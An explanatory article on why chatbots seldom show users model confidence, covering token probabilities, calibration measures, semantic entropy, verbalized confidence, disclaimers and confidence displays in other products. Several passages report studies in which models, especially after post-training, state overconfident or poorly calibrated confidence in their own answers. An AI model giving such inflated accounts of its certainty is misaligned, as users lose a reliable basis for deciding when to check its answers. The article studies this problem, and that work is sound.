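# Why AI products rarely show users how confident the model is

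## What does a language model compute about its own confidence?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write an answer in small steps. At each step they compute a probability for every piece of text that could come next. These probabilities show where in an answer the model strongly favoured one continuation and where several were close. Most users cannot see them, only the finished text and a general warning that the system can make mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) calls this warning ubiquitous across the major platforms.

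Companies may have commercial reasons for not showing users how confident a model is. Visible doubt could drive customers away, and the model's probabilities could help a rival copy it. There are also innocent explanations. The probabilities may be a poor guide to whether an answer is right, and users may not make good use of them even if they are reliable. To judge between these explanations, we need to know what the model computes, how much computing that takes, and what the results mean.

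### How a model writes a sentence

The pieces of text, called tokens, can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about three-quarters of an English word. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "Chuck" is one token, "Mangione" is two and "flugelhorn" is four ("fl", "ug", "el", "horn").

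Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show how a language model generates text using the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. In this example they are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one word, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. After "all" is added, the most probable next word is "the", at 0.77.

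A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable options. The software divides the raw scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature widens the differences between them. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. The same question can therefore produce different answers, especially at high temperatures. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) treats a generated text as one draw from a distribution of possible texts.

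Developers who use a model through its programming interface can request token probabilities, where the company still offers them. The interface returns each one as a logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability. A logprob near 0 means the model gave that token a probability near 1, and more negative values mean lower probabilities. A logprob of −0.11 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90, −0.69 to about 0.50 and −2.30 to about 0.10. Raising *e* to the power of the logprob gives the probability. In an example from *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a model classifies a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. "Neutral" gets a logprob of −0.0214, or 98%, and the runner-up, "Positive", gets −4.8219, or less than 1%.

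A token probability is the probability of a piece of text given the text before it, not the probability that a statement is true. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) points out that a model may give high likelihood to output that is fluent and wrong. Some models write hidden "reasoning" tokens before the visible answer. If that hidden text already gives a date as the answer, the date in the visible answer can get a probability close to 1 merely because it repeats the earlier one.

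### One sentence worked through

Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the model answers "The bridge opened in 1932." The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each word is one token.

| Token | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| bridge | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| opened | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| in | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 1932 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| . | 0.98 | −0.02 |

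The model gave "1932" and "opened" low probabilities for different reasons. At "1932", the rest of the probability went mostly to other years, so the low figure reflects uncertainty about the fact. At "opened", the rest went mostly to "was", which would have led to "was opened in 1932", a phrase with the same meaning. A low probability alone doesn't show whether the model is uncertain about a fact or choosing between equivalent wordings.

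The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the six probabilities, about 0.23. Adding the logprobs gives the same result, since they sum to −1.49 and *e*<sup>−1.49</sup> is about 0.23. This is the chance that the model would produce exactly this string of tokens, and it shrinks as a text gets longer, even when each token is very likely. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) shows a real 14-token reply consisting of a blue heart emoji and its name. Each token has a probability of at least 89%, but the product is 72%.

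Dividing the sum by the number of tokens before converting back removes the effect of length. For the bridge sentence, this gives −1.49 ÷ 6, or about −0.25, which converts to a typical token probability (the geometric mean) of 0.78. Google's developer interface returns an average of this kind with the answer, and Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* describes it as a score for comparing answers of different lengths. The average has the opposite weakness to the product, because one improbable token barely changes it in a long answer. If a 300-word answer has about 400 tokens, all with a probability of 0.98 except one date at 0.50, the average falls only from 0.980 to 0.978.

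Such numbers are not difficult to display. Villavicencio and Pan's team shaded words a darker red the lower their probability, with a threshold the reader could move. Berry's tool leaves tokens above roughly 70% uncoloured and shades the rest from pale yellow to deep red as their probability falls. In the bridge sentence, it would usefully colour "1932", but it would also colour "opened", a false alarm.

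Small technical choices can change what the reader sees. When a word consists of several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues average their logprobs. If the model had split the year into "19" at 0.95 and "32" at 0.53, the probability of that year would still be about 0.50, but the averaged logprobs would convert to a probability of 0.71, and a 70% threshold would not flag the year.

The same problem is worse when the label covers the whole sentence. Suppose a designer labels scores of 0.75 and above "high confidence", scores from 0.40 to just under 0.75 "medium", and lower scores "low". The bridge sentence would be labeled "high" based on its average (0.78), "medium" based on the date alone (0.50) and "low" based on the product (0.23). The date is what matters to someone who wants to know when the bridge opened. A score for a phrase, claim or sentence is called segment-level confidence, and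 to compute it the software must first identify which tokens express the claim.

### Asking again, or asking outright

Token probabilities are one of three common ways to estimate a model's confidence. Another is to run the model several times on the same question and count how often the answers agree. If six of ten samples give 1932, three give 1930 and one gives 1931, the agreement score is 0.6, the share of samples that match the most common answer. The answers have to be compared by meaning. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that comparing exact strings would understate agreement, because "1932" and "it opened in 1932" are the same answer in different words. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and computes how widely they spread across the groups. Neither measure signals low confidence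 merely because the wording varies.

The remaining kind is verbalized confidence, which the model states in its own text. A developer can ask the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", the wording used in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026). The model might then reply "1932, 0.95". It generates the 0.95 as tokens, by the same procedure as the rest of the reply, rather than reading it from the softmax probabilities, so the number need not match them. In the invented bridge example, the three estimates for one date are 0.50, 0.6 and 0.95.

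They also differ in cost. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, put token probabilities at the cost of a single run of the model, which is the run that produced the answer anyway. Agreement among *k* samples costs about *k* runs, and a developer who requests extra answers from OpenAI's models pays for the tokens in each of them. Verbalized confidence adds only a few tokens if the model states it along with the answer. Some researchers obtain it separately, by showing the model its own answer and asking for a probability, as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), and then it takes a second request. So token probabilities come free with every answer, while the other two need at least some further computation. (Free here refers to the model's work. Somebody still has to write the software that stores the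 numbers, summarizes them and puts them on a screen.)

Lin and colleagues list other methods, including small classifiers that use the model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is correct. The classifiers take little compute to run, but they require access to the model's internals, so usually only the company that owns a closed commercial model could build them for it.

### What would make an estimate good

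A system's confidence scores are calibrated when they match the share of its answers that are right. Suppose it gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.7. If seven are right, the scores are calibrated, and if only four are right, the system is overconfident. A real test needs far more than ten answers, since luck alone could turn seven into five or nine. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, often ten of them, and find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

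Calibration alone is a modest achievement. A system that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets seven out of ten right has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't help the user find the three wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In this example, all 21 pairs of right and wrong answers are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

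A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be overconfident. If it gave the seven right answers scores of 0.99 and the three wrong ones 0.95, its AUROC would be 1.0, but its average confidence would be about 0.98 with only 70% of its answers right. A user who saw "95%" next to a wrong answer would be badly misled, whereas a display that only flagged the three lowest scores would pick out exactly the errors.

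Which property matters more therefore depends on the display. A printed percentage requires calibration, while highlighting the weakest claims mostly requires discrimination. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer can use answers already marked right or wrong to fit a correction that maps each raw score to the success rate observed at that score. Custers and Aslansefat use such a step before they treat logprobs as evidence that a task has succeeded. A correction can't improve discrimination if it keeps the scores in the same order. The section "Is the signal accurate enough to show?" covers how well actual models do on both properties.

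### Displays, disclaimers and links

A confidence display is any interface element that shows the user how sure the system is of an answer or part of it, such as a percentage, a coloured word, a bar, or a label like "low confidence". Designers were working with these displays before chatbots. Google PAIR's *Explainability Trust*, a chapter of design guidance for AI products, covers how and when to show users a prediction's confidence. Apple has advised developers to translate confidence values into concepts that people already understand, and to leave the values out if the developer does not know how they relate to the quality of the results.

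The fixed line under a chat window is a static disclaimer, not a confidence display, because it is the same for every answer. Like the constant score of 0.7 described above, it may be accurate about the system's answers as a whole, but it doesn't help the reader tell the doubtful date from the safe one.

A product can show a disclaimer and a dozen source links without showing how confident the model is. A link shows the reader where to check a claim, which can be more useful than a probability, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely the claim is to be right, and the linked page may not support the claim. In Google's developer interface, a citation consists of a web address, a title and the position of the passage it belongs to, while the logprobs are in a separate field.

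It is easier to understand why products leave out agreement scores, which multiply the computing bill, and verbalized confidence, which somebody has to request. The omission of token probabilities is harder to explain by cost, because the model already computes them as it writes every answer. Google Cloud recommends them to developers as a way to understand model uncertainty and spot possible hallucinations, but the person reading the answer almost never sees them, whether as numbers, colours or a plain label.

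## Which AI products show confidence, and how?

Judging by the companies' own documentation, none of the big general-purpose chatbots normally shows users how confident the model is in an answer. Users get a fixed warning and, when the answer draws on a web search, links to sources. Google's Gemini is a partial exception because for years its users could press a button that highlighted doubtful statements in an answer, though it is unclear whether they still can. Confidence displays are more common in tools for narrower jobs, such as reading invoices or predicting the shapes of proteins.

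### Warnings and links

OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page still being updated in autumn 2026, lists common errors such as wrong dates and invented quotes. It advises users to verify important information and to open the cited links when ChatGPT has searched the web. The entry headed "Confidence isn't reliability" is about answers that sound sure but are wrong, and the page mentions no score or label that users could go by instead. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* similarly advises users to scrutinize high-stakes answers and read the pages Claude cites, because its summary may leave out context. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* describes Gemini's errors in the same general terms and mentions in-product disclaimers as part of Google's effort to be open about the limits of language models.

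The wording of on-screen disclaimers hardly differs between companies. The blog post *AI Disclaimers* (mvark, 2024) lists the disclaimers several chatbots showed in June 2024. ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." and Claude's was nearly the same. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, had no disclaimer at the time, though it puts numbered source links in its answers. Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram, has shown a notice that its messages may be inaccurate or inappropriate.

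Some websites report that ChatGPT or Gemini now displays a confidence score, but OpenAI and Google don't describe one in these help pages. A user can ask any chatbot for a percentage, but that produces only verbalized confidence. AI companies know about the alternatives. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues, several of whom did the work at Meta, tested confidence labels and percentages on chatbot answers with more than 5,000 people.

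Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, follows the same pattern. According to Microsoft, it provides source references for answers based on business documents, and Word shows a notice that AI-generated content may contain errors. Microsoft says overreliance can lead to loss of trust and "product abandonment", which is a commercial reason to help users find the errors. However, the remedy it names is to add disclaimers and leave users to review the answers.

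In October 2025 Microsoft told administrators of its workplace Copilot Chat that users would see no AI disclaimer by default (Microsoft, 2025). It explained that some users had found the warning too distracting and others too subtle (Windows Latest, 2025). Administrators who wanted a warning could switch on a bolder one with a link to their organization's AI policy. By December Microsoft had revised its notice to administrators, and it now describes the default as the "current" experience. But Topedia's *Extend the AI disclaimer in Copilot Chat with an internal AI policy* quotes the setting's description, in which the options are still no disclaimer or a bold one. It is therefore unclear what employees see if their administrator has changed nothing.

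The consumer version of Copilot had much stronger wording in its terms of use, where few users look. In the terms that took effect in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) called Copilot "for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. After the phrase drew attention, Microsoft said it would update it, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft's Copilot terms say it's for 'entertainment purposes only'*.

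Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI would keep advising users to check the chatbot's answers until the system is "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source*. By that standard, a general warning could remain for a long time, even if the model becomes very good at most questions.

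Users don't much like these warnings. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, a nonprofit that runs public-information campaigns. Seventy percent already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When respondents marked phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices, four liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it, compared with only 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes".

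Some respondents wanted something more specific than either phrase. One asked how often AI is wrong, and another asked which kinds of answers are more reliable. Kelley and colleagues recommend fewer vague warnings, clearer advice on checking, and information about testing and improvements. Their recommendations don't include showing users an error rate or a confidence estimate, although that would come closer to answering both questions.

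### Medical warnings in the answer itself

A model can also put a warning in its own text, and in medicine this used to be fairly common. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. It counted an output as having a disclaimer only if the model acknowledged in some way that it was not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor was not enough.

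The share of answers to the medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The share of image interpretations that included one fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Most of the 2025 models gave no disclaimers.

These disclaimers were boilerplate, not confidence estimates, and companies may have had good reasons to cut them as the models improved. Sharma and colleagues found fewer disclaimers where models read the images more accurately. But a more accurate model still makes some errors, and the chatbots' documentation describes no answer-specific signal to replace the disclaimers. The study measured only how often disclaimers appeared, so we can't tell from it whether companies removed them on purpose or they declined as a side effect of training.

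### Gemini's double-check button

Google came closest to a confidence display in a mass-market chatbot. In September 2023 it announced that users of Bard, now called Gemini, could press a "G" button below an answer to search the web for content that supported or contradicted it. Bard then coloured individual statements, and users could click one to see what the search had found.

In an example from Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*, Bard's history of Radiohead turned mostly green, but a sentence crediting the band with nine Brit Awards turned brown because the search had found contradictory information. According to Platformer, the band had won none.

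The colours were sometimes hard to interpret. By May 2024, when orange had replaced brown, Google explained that orange meant Search had found either content likely to differ from the statement or nothing relevant. A false claim and a true but obscure one could therefore look the same. A statement without a highlight either had too little information to evaluate or was not meant to convey facts. A green highlight meant only that Search had found similar content, which was not necessarily the model's source.

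The highlighting was based on comparing the text with search results, not on the model's probabilities, so a statement could turn orange even if the model had given every token in it a probability near 1. It therefore didn't show the model's confidence, though the result of such a check may be more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a sentence. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in the company's collection of design examples, presents the colours as a good way to express uncertainty visually, but Microsoft's own documentation for Copilot relies on disclaimers and source references.

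Google did not run the check automatically. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product, told Platformer that people use the chatbot for many things that don't need checking, such as poems and draft emails. This is a reason not to check everything, but it doesn't explain why Google left factual questions unchecked unless the user pressed a button. By May 2025 Google was describing drop-down links to related content for "fact-seeking prompts", which suggests Gemini already treated such questions differently. Cost may also have been a reason, since every check requires more searching and computing.

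*Gemini's Double-Check Response* (2026), a video tutorial from May, still shows where to find the feature in the menu. By October 2026, the Google help article that once explained the colours, now titled *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covered only source links and the button that opens them. Google may have withdrawn the feature or just stopped documenting it there.

### Where confidence displays exist

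Several other products rate their own output, or used to. They differ in how much of the output each rating covers and in what the user can do about a low rating.

| Product | What it shows | What each rating covers | Who gets it | What a low rating can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone voicemail transcription | The words "low confidence" | A whole transcript | Phone owners | Playing the recording |
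| Document-reading services such as Azure Document Intelligence and Amazon Textract | A number | A field or a word | Business customers | Sending the item to a human reviewer |
| Devin, a coding agent | Green, yellow or red | A whole task | Software teams | Clarifying the task or approving the plan first |
| AlphaFold Protein Structure Database | Four colours | One amino acid | Biologists | Leaving that region out, or doing an experiment |
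| OpenAI's Playground, in its older text-completion mode | A range of colours | One token | Developers | Looking at the alternatives, or changing the prompt |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has the most developed display of the five. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and AlphaFold gives each one a confidence score from 0 to 100. The database colours the predicted structure dark blue above 90, light blue from 70 to 90, yellow from 50 to 70 and orange below 50. A biologist can quickly see, for example, that the prediction is reliable for the core of a protein but not for a trailing loop. Low scores can also be informative, because they often occur where the protein has no fixed shape.

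The AlphaFold score also differs from a token probability in that it estimates how correct the output is. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) explains that part of the network learns to predict how closely each piece of the structure will match the one found by experiment. The developers could train and test this estimate against thousands of known structures.

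Document-reading services extract items such as the total and the due date from a scanned invoice. Microsoft's Azure service returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each field, and Amazon's uses a scale of 0 to 100. The scores go to the customer's software, so the clerk who handles the invoice sees them only if the customer has built a screen to show them. Usually the software compares each score with a threshold and sends the fields that fall below it to a person.

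A business would pay for confidence scores because they can reduce how much its staff have to check. Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a day and 500 have a field that scores below the threshold. Without scores, staff would have to check all 10,000 or risk letting errors through. If the scores rank errors well, they can check only the 500 and catch most of the mistakes.

Cognition's AI agent, Devin, rates a task before doing most of the work. Cognition introduced these traffic-light ratings in 2025 to indicate how likely Devin was to complete the task. When the rating is low, Devin can wait for the user to approve the plan or supply missing details, which wastes less effort than writing the wrong program.

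### What separates these products from the chatbots

Most of the displays in the table are for businesses or experts, but there are exceptions to the pattern of showing confidence to professional customers and not to the public. Apple's voicemail transcription and Gemini's double-check button are available to ordinary users. Microsoft 365 Copilot is sold to businesses, yet its documentation describes disclaimers and source links, not confidence scores.

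The type of task explains more. A voicemail contains particular words, an invoice has one total and a protein structure can be compared with an experiment, so the developer can mark thousands of outputs right or wrong and test whether the confidence scores are reliable. Code is harder to mark right or wrong, but a team can still run tests and see whether it accepted the finished work. People ask a chatbot for dates and drug doses, but also for sympathy and wedding speeches, where a confidence percentage would be meaningless, so no single measure of correctness covers all of these requests.

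The variety of requests chatbots get is a good reason not to put one confidence score on every answer, but a weaker reason not to mark any individual claims. A confidence display could skip statements that aren't meant as facts, as Google's double-check feature did.

Products that show confidence all give users a useful way to respond to a low score, even if it is only to leave part of a protein structure out of an analysis. Ease of checking the output does not distinguish these products from those that don't show confidence, since playing a voicemail takes seconds while determining a protein structure by experiment can take months. Chatbots could offer a useful response too. ChatGPT can search the web, so a doubtful date could trigger a search or come with a button that starts one.

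The comparison covers only a handful of products, which differ in several ways at once, so it can't show why some display confidence and others don't. Microsoft sells confidence scores for invoices but relies on disclaimers in Copilot. OpenAI coloured tokens for developers in its Playground but describes no such display for ChatGPT users. These examples rule out the simplest commercial explanation, that AI companies never let customers see doubt. If these companies have a commercial motive for leaving confidence out, it must apply to chatbots and not to their other products.

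### Colouring the tokens

Lack of engineering skill is not the obstacle. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, built an open-source tool that displays token probabilities in a web browser, with no programming required of the user. It also has 18 metrics for judging answers and connections to ten providers of language models. Lucas and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no standard web interface offers token probabilities to non-technical people in an accessible visual form. If a small team from research institutes and a French software company can build one, a company with a billion users can too, provided the probabilities are available. (Outside tools depend on what each provider returns, a matter for "Why are token probabilities being withheld from developers?")

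Lucas and colleagues designed the tool for technical experts, domain experts and compliance officers, but recommend token probabilities only to the technical experts. For a pharmacologist checking answers about drug interactions, they suggest measures of whether the answer agrees with its sources and whether several AI judges agree about its quality.

The colouring can also be very busy. When Berry asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o about an essay by Italo Calvino, their answers totalled under 700 tokens, and the tool counted 174 places where the chosen token had a probability below 70%. One token Gemini chose had a probability of just under 12%, with several others nearly as likely. In an essay-style answer, many of these uncertain choices are presumably about wording, like "opened" in the bridge sentence. A scholar comparing texts may want to see all of them, but someone who only wants to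 know which facts to check would have to ignore most of the colour.

So a confidence display that is easy to build may be of little use to most people. A useful one would need to find the claims in a response, give each a tested score and leave everything else unmarked. That would take more work, but it is an ordinary product-development problem for companies of this size if the underlying signal is good enough.

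### What designers are told, and what they do

Google and Apple have published advice on showing confidence, and neither tells designers to always show it. Google PAIR's guidance offers several formats: categories (such as high, medium and low), percentages, graphics, or a short list of alternative answers. It advises leaving confidence out when it would not affect the user's decision, and reconsidering it when it could mislead people, since a figure that is too high may lead them to accept a wrong result without thinking. It also recommends testing with users to find out whether showing confidence helps.

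In the machine-learning chapter of its *Human Interface Guidelines*, Apple prefers suggestions that people can act on. For example, a travel app should tell customers that now is a good time to buy a ticket instead of showing the probability that the fare will rise. Numbers are appropriate where people expect them, as in weather forecasts. Apple also recommends changing what a product does based on the model's confidence. Its Photos app shows pictures of a person when the match is strong and asks the user to confirm a weaker match. When confidence is low, Apple says designers should generally avoid showing the result.

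A chatbot that followed this advice might search before answering, suggest that the user check the year the bridge opened, or leave the year out. It would not put "50%" after the date. Design guidance therefore gives companies reasonable support for not displaying raw probabilities, but less for showing the same warning whatever the confidence.

People who communicate uncertain information often leave the uncertainty out, even when they aren't selling an AI product. For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2020), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people read data, surveyed 90 people who regularly made charts for others at work and interviewed 13 influential designers. They generally agreed that showing uncertainty was valuable, but leaving it out was the norm.

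Chart authors' reasons for leaving out uncertainty resemble both kinds of explanation for the chatbots. They worried about overwhelming readers or obscuring the main message, and some lacked the information or did not know how to calculate it. Some also did not want their data to look questionable. Hullman argues that a chart implies that the pattern in it is real, and that showing uncertainty invites readers to doubt this. A chart's author and a chatbot company could both leave out uncertainty for that reason without intending to deceive, though the company also risks losing subscriptions.

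## Is the signal accurate enough to show?

A company that doesn't show its chatbot's confidence can reasonably argue that the number would mislead people. If a chatbot printed "95%" beside answers that were right 60% of the time, users would be worse off than with no number, because they would have a reason to stop checking. This argument is strong for raw token probabilities in long answers and for the percentages chatbots give when asked. It is weaker for some newer methods, though none of them can yet give a reliable percentage for everything people ask.

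### Wording and truth

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it gives these answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, the chance that it will name Paris is at least 0.95, but no single wording has a probability above 0.40. A display that used the probability of the exact wording would therefore mark Paris as doubtful.

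The opposite error, high confidence in a wrong answer, is harder to fix. Models learn from text that repeats popular mistakes, so if most pages on a subject give the same false date, a model can assign that date a high probability every time someone asks. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings, which solves the Paris problem, doesn't help here because all the wordings contain the same mistake.

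In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish consistent errors from "confabulations", wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). An uncertainty estimate can catch this kind of error because the probability is split between the two answers, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

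### After a long chain of reasoning

Hidden reasoning adds another problem. Once the model has settled on a date in its reasoning, repeating that date in the visible answer can get a probability near 1, even if the date is wrong. Any doubt shows up in the reasoning, where the model chose between possible dates.

Two studies of written-out reasoning fit this account, though neither tests it directly. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that reasoning concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer tokens, and *Token Signature* (2025) found that on maths word problems, later tokens tend to get higher probabilities. In the first study, the probabilities were still more concentrated for right answers than for wrong ones, so they carry some information about whether an answer is right. But a display that rounds to whole percentages might show 99% for both.

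An obvious remedy is to look at the probabilities throughout the reasoning, not just at the end. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested a popular score of this kind on 500 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each by a small open model. The score averages how concentrated the probabilities are over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. When used to rank correct attempts above wrong ones at the same problem, it had an AUROC of 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on grade-school ones. Ranking shorter attempts higher did better, at 0.715 and 0.636. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score's AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance.

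The reason is partly statistical, since the wrong attempts tended to be longer and a longer text gives the average more chances to dip. The test used only one small model and only maths problems. It also compared attempts at the same problem, so the score might still help tell hard problems from easy ones, which would be useful to someone reading a single answer.

### A worked calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, has this formula:

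ECE = Σ (n<sub>k</sub> / N) × |a<sub>k</sub> − c<sub>k</sub>|

Here n<sub>k</sub> is the number of answers in band *k*, N is the total number of answers, a<sub>k</sub> is the share of the band's answers that are right, and c<sub>k</sub> is their average confidence. Suppose a chatbot has answered 100 questions:

| Band | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
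| Low | 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The weighted gaps between confidence and accuracy add up to 0.115, so the confidence scores are off by 11.5 percentage points on average. The gap is largest in the high-confidence band, where users are least likely to check the answer.

A developer could replace the three confidence levels with 35%, 60% and 80%, and the error on these 100 answers would disappear. Users would then never see a figure above 80%. The correction would also work only if new questions resembled the ones used to fit it, which is much more likely with invoices than with a chatbot.

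### What post-training does to calibration

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published calibration plots for multiple-choice questions. Before post-training, the probability the model assigned to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right, but the match was clearly worse afterwards. Multiple choice is also a favourable test, because the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D) and the choice of wording hardly matters.

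The same confidence score can correspond to very different accuracy in different models. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when it gave similar probabilities. Showing users "96%" would have been roughly accurate for GPT-4 but badly misleading for GPT-3.5.

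Developers can correct much of a model's calibration error. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained on people's preferences between answers had a calibration error of 0.195. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one fitted number, cut this to 0.113, and further training aimed at calibration cut it to 0.024. However, training only for low calibration error pushed the model towards random guessing. Its calibration error was close to zero, but only 25% of its answers were right.

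Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on open-ended questions, using agreement among sampled answers as the confidence score. Models without post-training were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was not reliable in models with post-training or in models that reasoned before answering.

Their explanation starts from the way initial training rewards accurate probabilities. If a model puts 70% on its favourite answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could improve its training score by lowering the 70%. To do so, it must be able to predict which answer it will give before it writes the first word. That is feasible for the capital of France, but much less so for a problem whose answer emerges only after pages of working. A modern chatbot has been through post-training and often reasons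 first, so it falls outside the favourable case on both counts. (Why post-training makes models overconfident is a matter for "Why do training and benchmarks reward certainty?")

### Counting meanings

Semantic entropy was designed to deal with the wording problem. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and have a language model put two in the same group if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy over the groups:

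semantic entropy = −Σ p<sub>g</sub> ln p<sub>g</sub>

In the simplest version, p<sub>g</sub> is the share of samples in group *g*. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, six samples gave 1932, three gave 1930 and one gave 1931, so the result is about 0.90. If all ten samples gave 1932 in ten different wordings, the result would be 0, whereas an entropy over exact wordings would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

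Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. An AUROC of 0.790 means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, semantic entropy gave the right answer the better score about four times out of five.

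The confidence signal can produce false alarms. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different answers and reported uncertainty, even though they agree.

Later results cast doubt on whether the extra samples are worth the computation. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared methods on short factual questions using five open models. On two standard question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ, the probability of the single most likely answer beat semantic entropy for every model, in one case by 0.797 to 0.554. The paper's sampling method deliberately makes the answers differ from each other, which may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Still, the result suggests that for short answers, the probability of the most likely answer can work about as well as semantic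 entropy without the extra samples.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) benchmarked 21 estimation methods on trivia, maths and programming. When models answered directly, the two best methods overall sampled several answers and measured how similar they were in meaning. The best method that needed only one answer multiplied together the probabilities of that answer's tokens.

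How well the scores worked depended heavily on the task. For the smallest Qwen model in the benchmark, a score based on average token probability had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia, 0.64 on programming and 0.39 on maths, where it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. (The model had to answer the maths problems without working them out, and got nearly all of them wrong.) On trivia, the 16 methods had calibration errors between 41 and 74 percentage points. Several ranked the answers fairly well, but none of the raw scores were accurate enough to show users as a percentage. The model has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the main chatbots, so those models may not have errors of this size.

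### Asking the model for a number

Verbalized confidence has a poor reputation, and a test on recent models supports that reputation. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,953 responses to hard benchmark questions from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.610. Rescaling the confidence scores using answers already marked right or wrong reduced the calibration error to 0.034, but the AUROC stayed at 0.610 because the rescaling didn't change the order of the scores.

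*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) shows how much the correction depends on the task. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.329 when it rated humour and 0.624 when it rated one dimension of emotion in text. Rescaling the confidence scores separately for each task reduced these errors to 0.031 and 0.005. A chatbot company would have to work out which correction applies to each new message.

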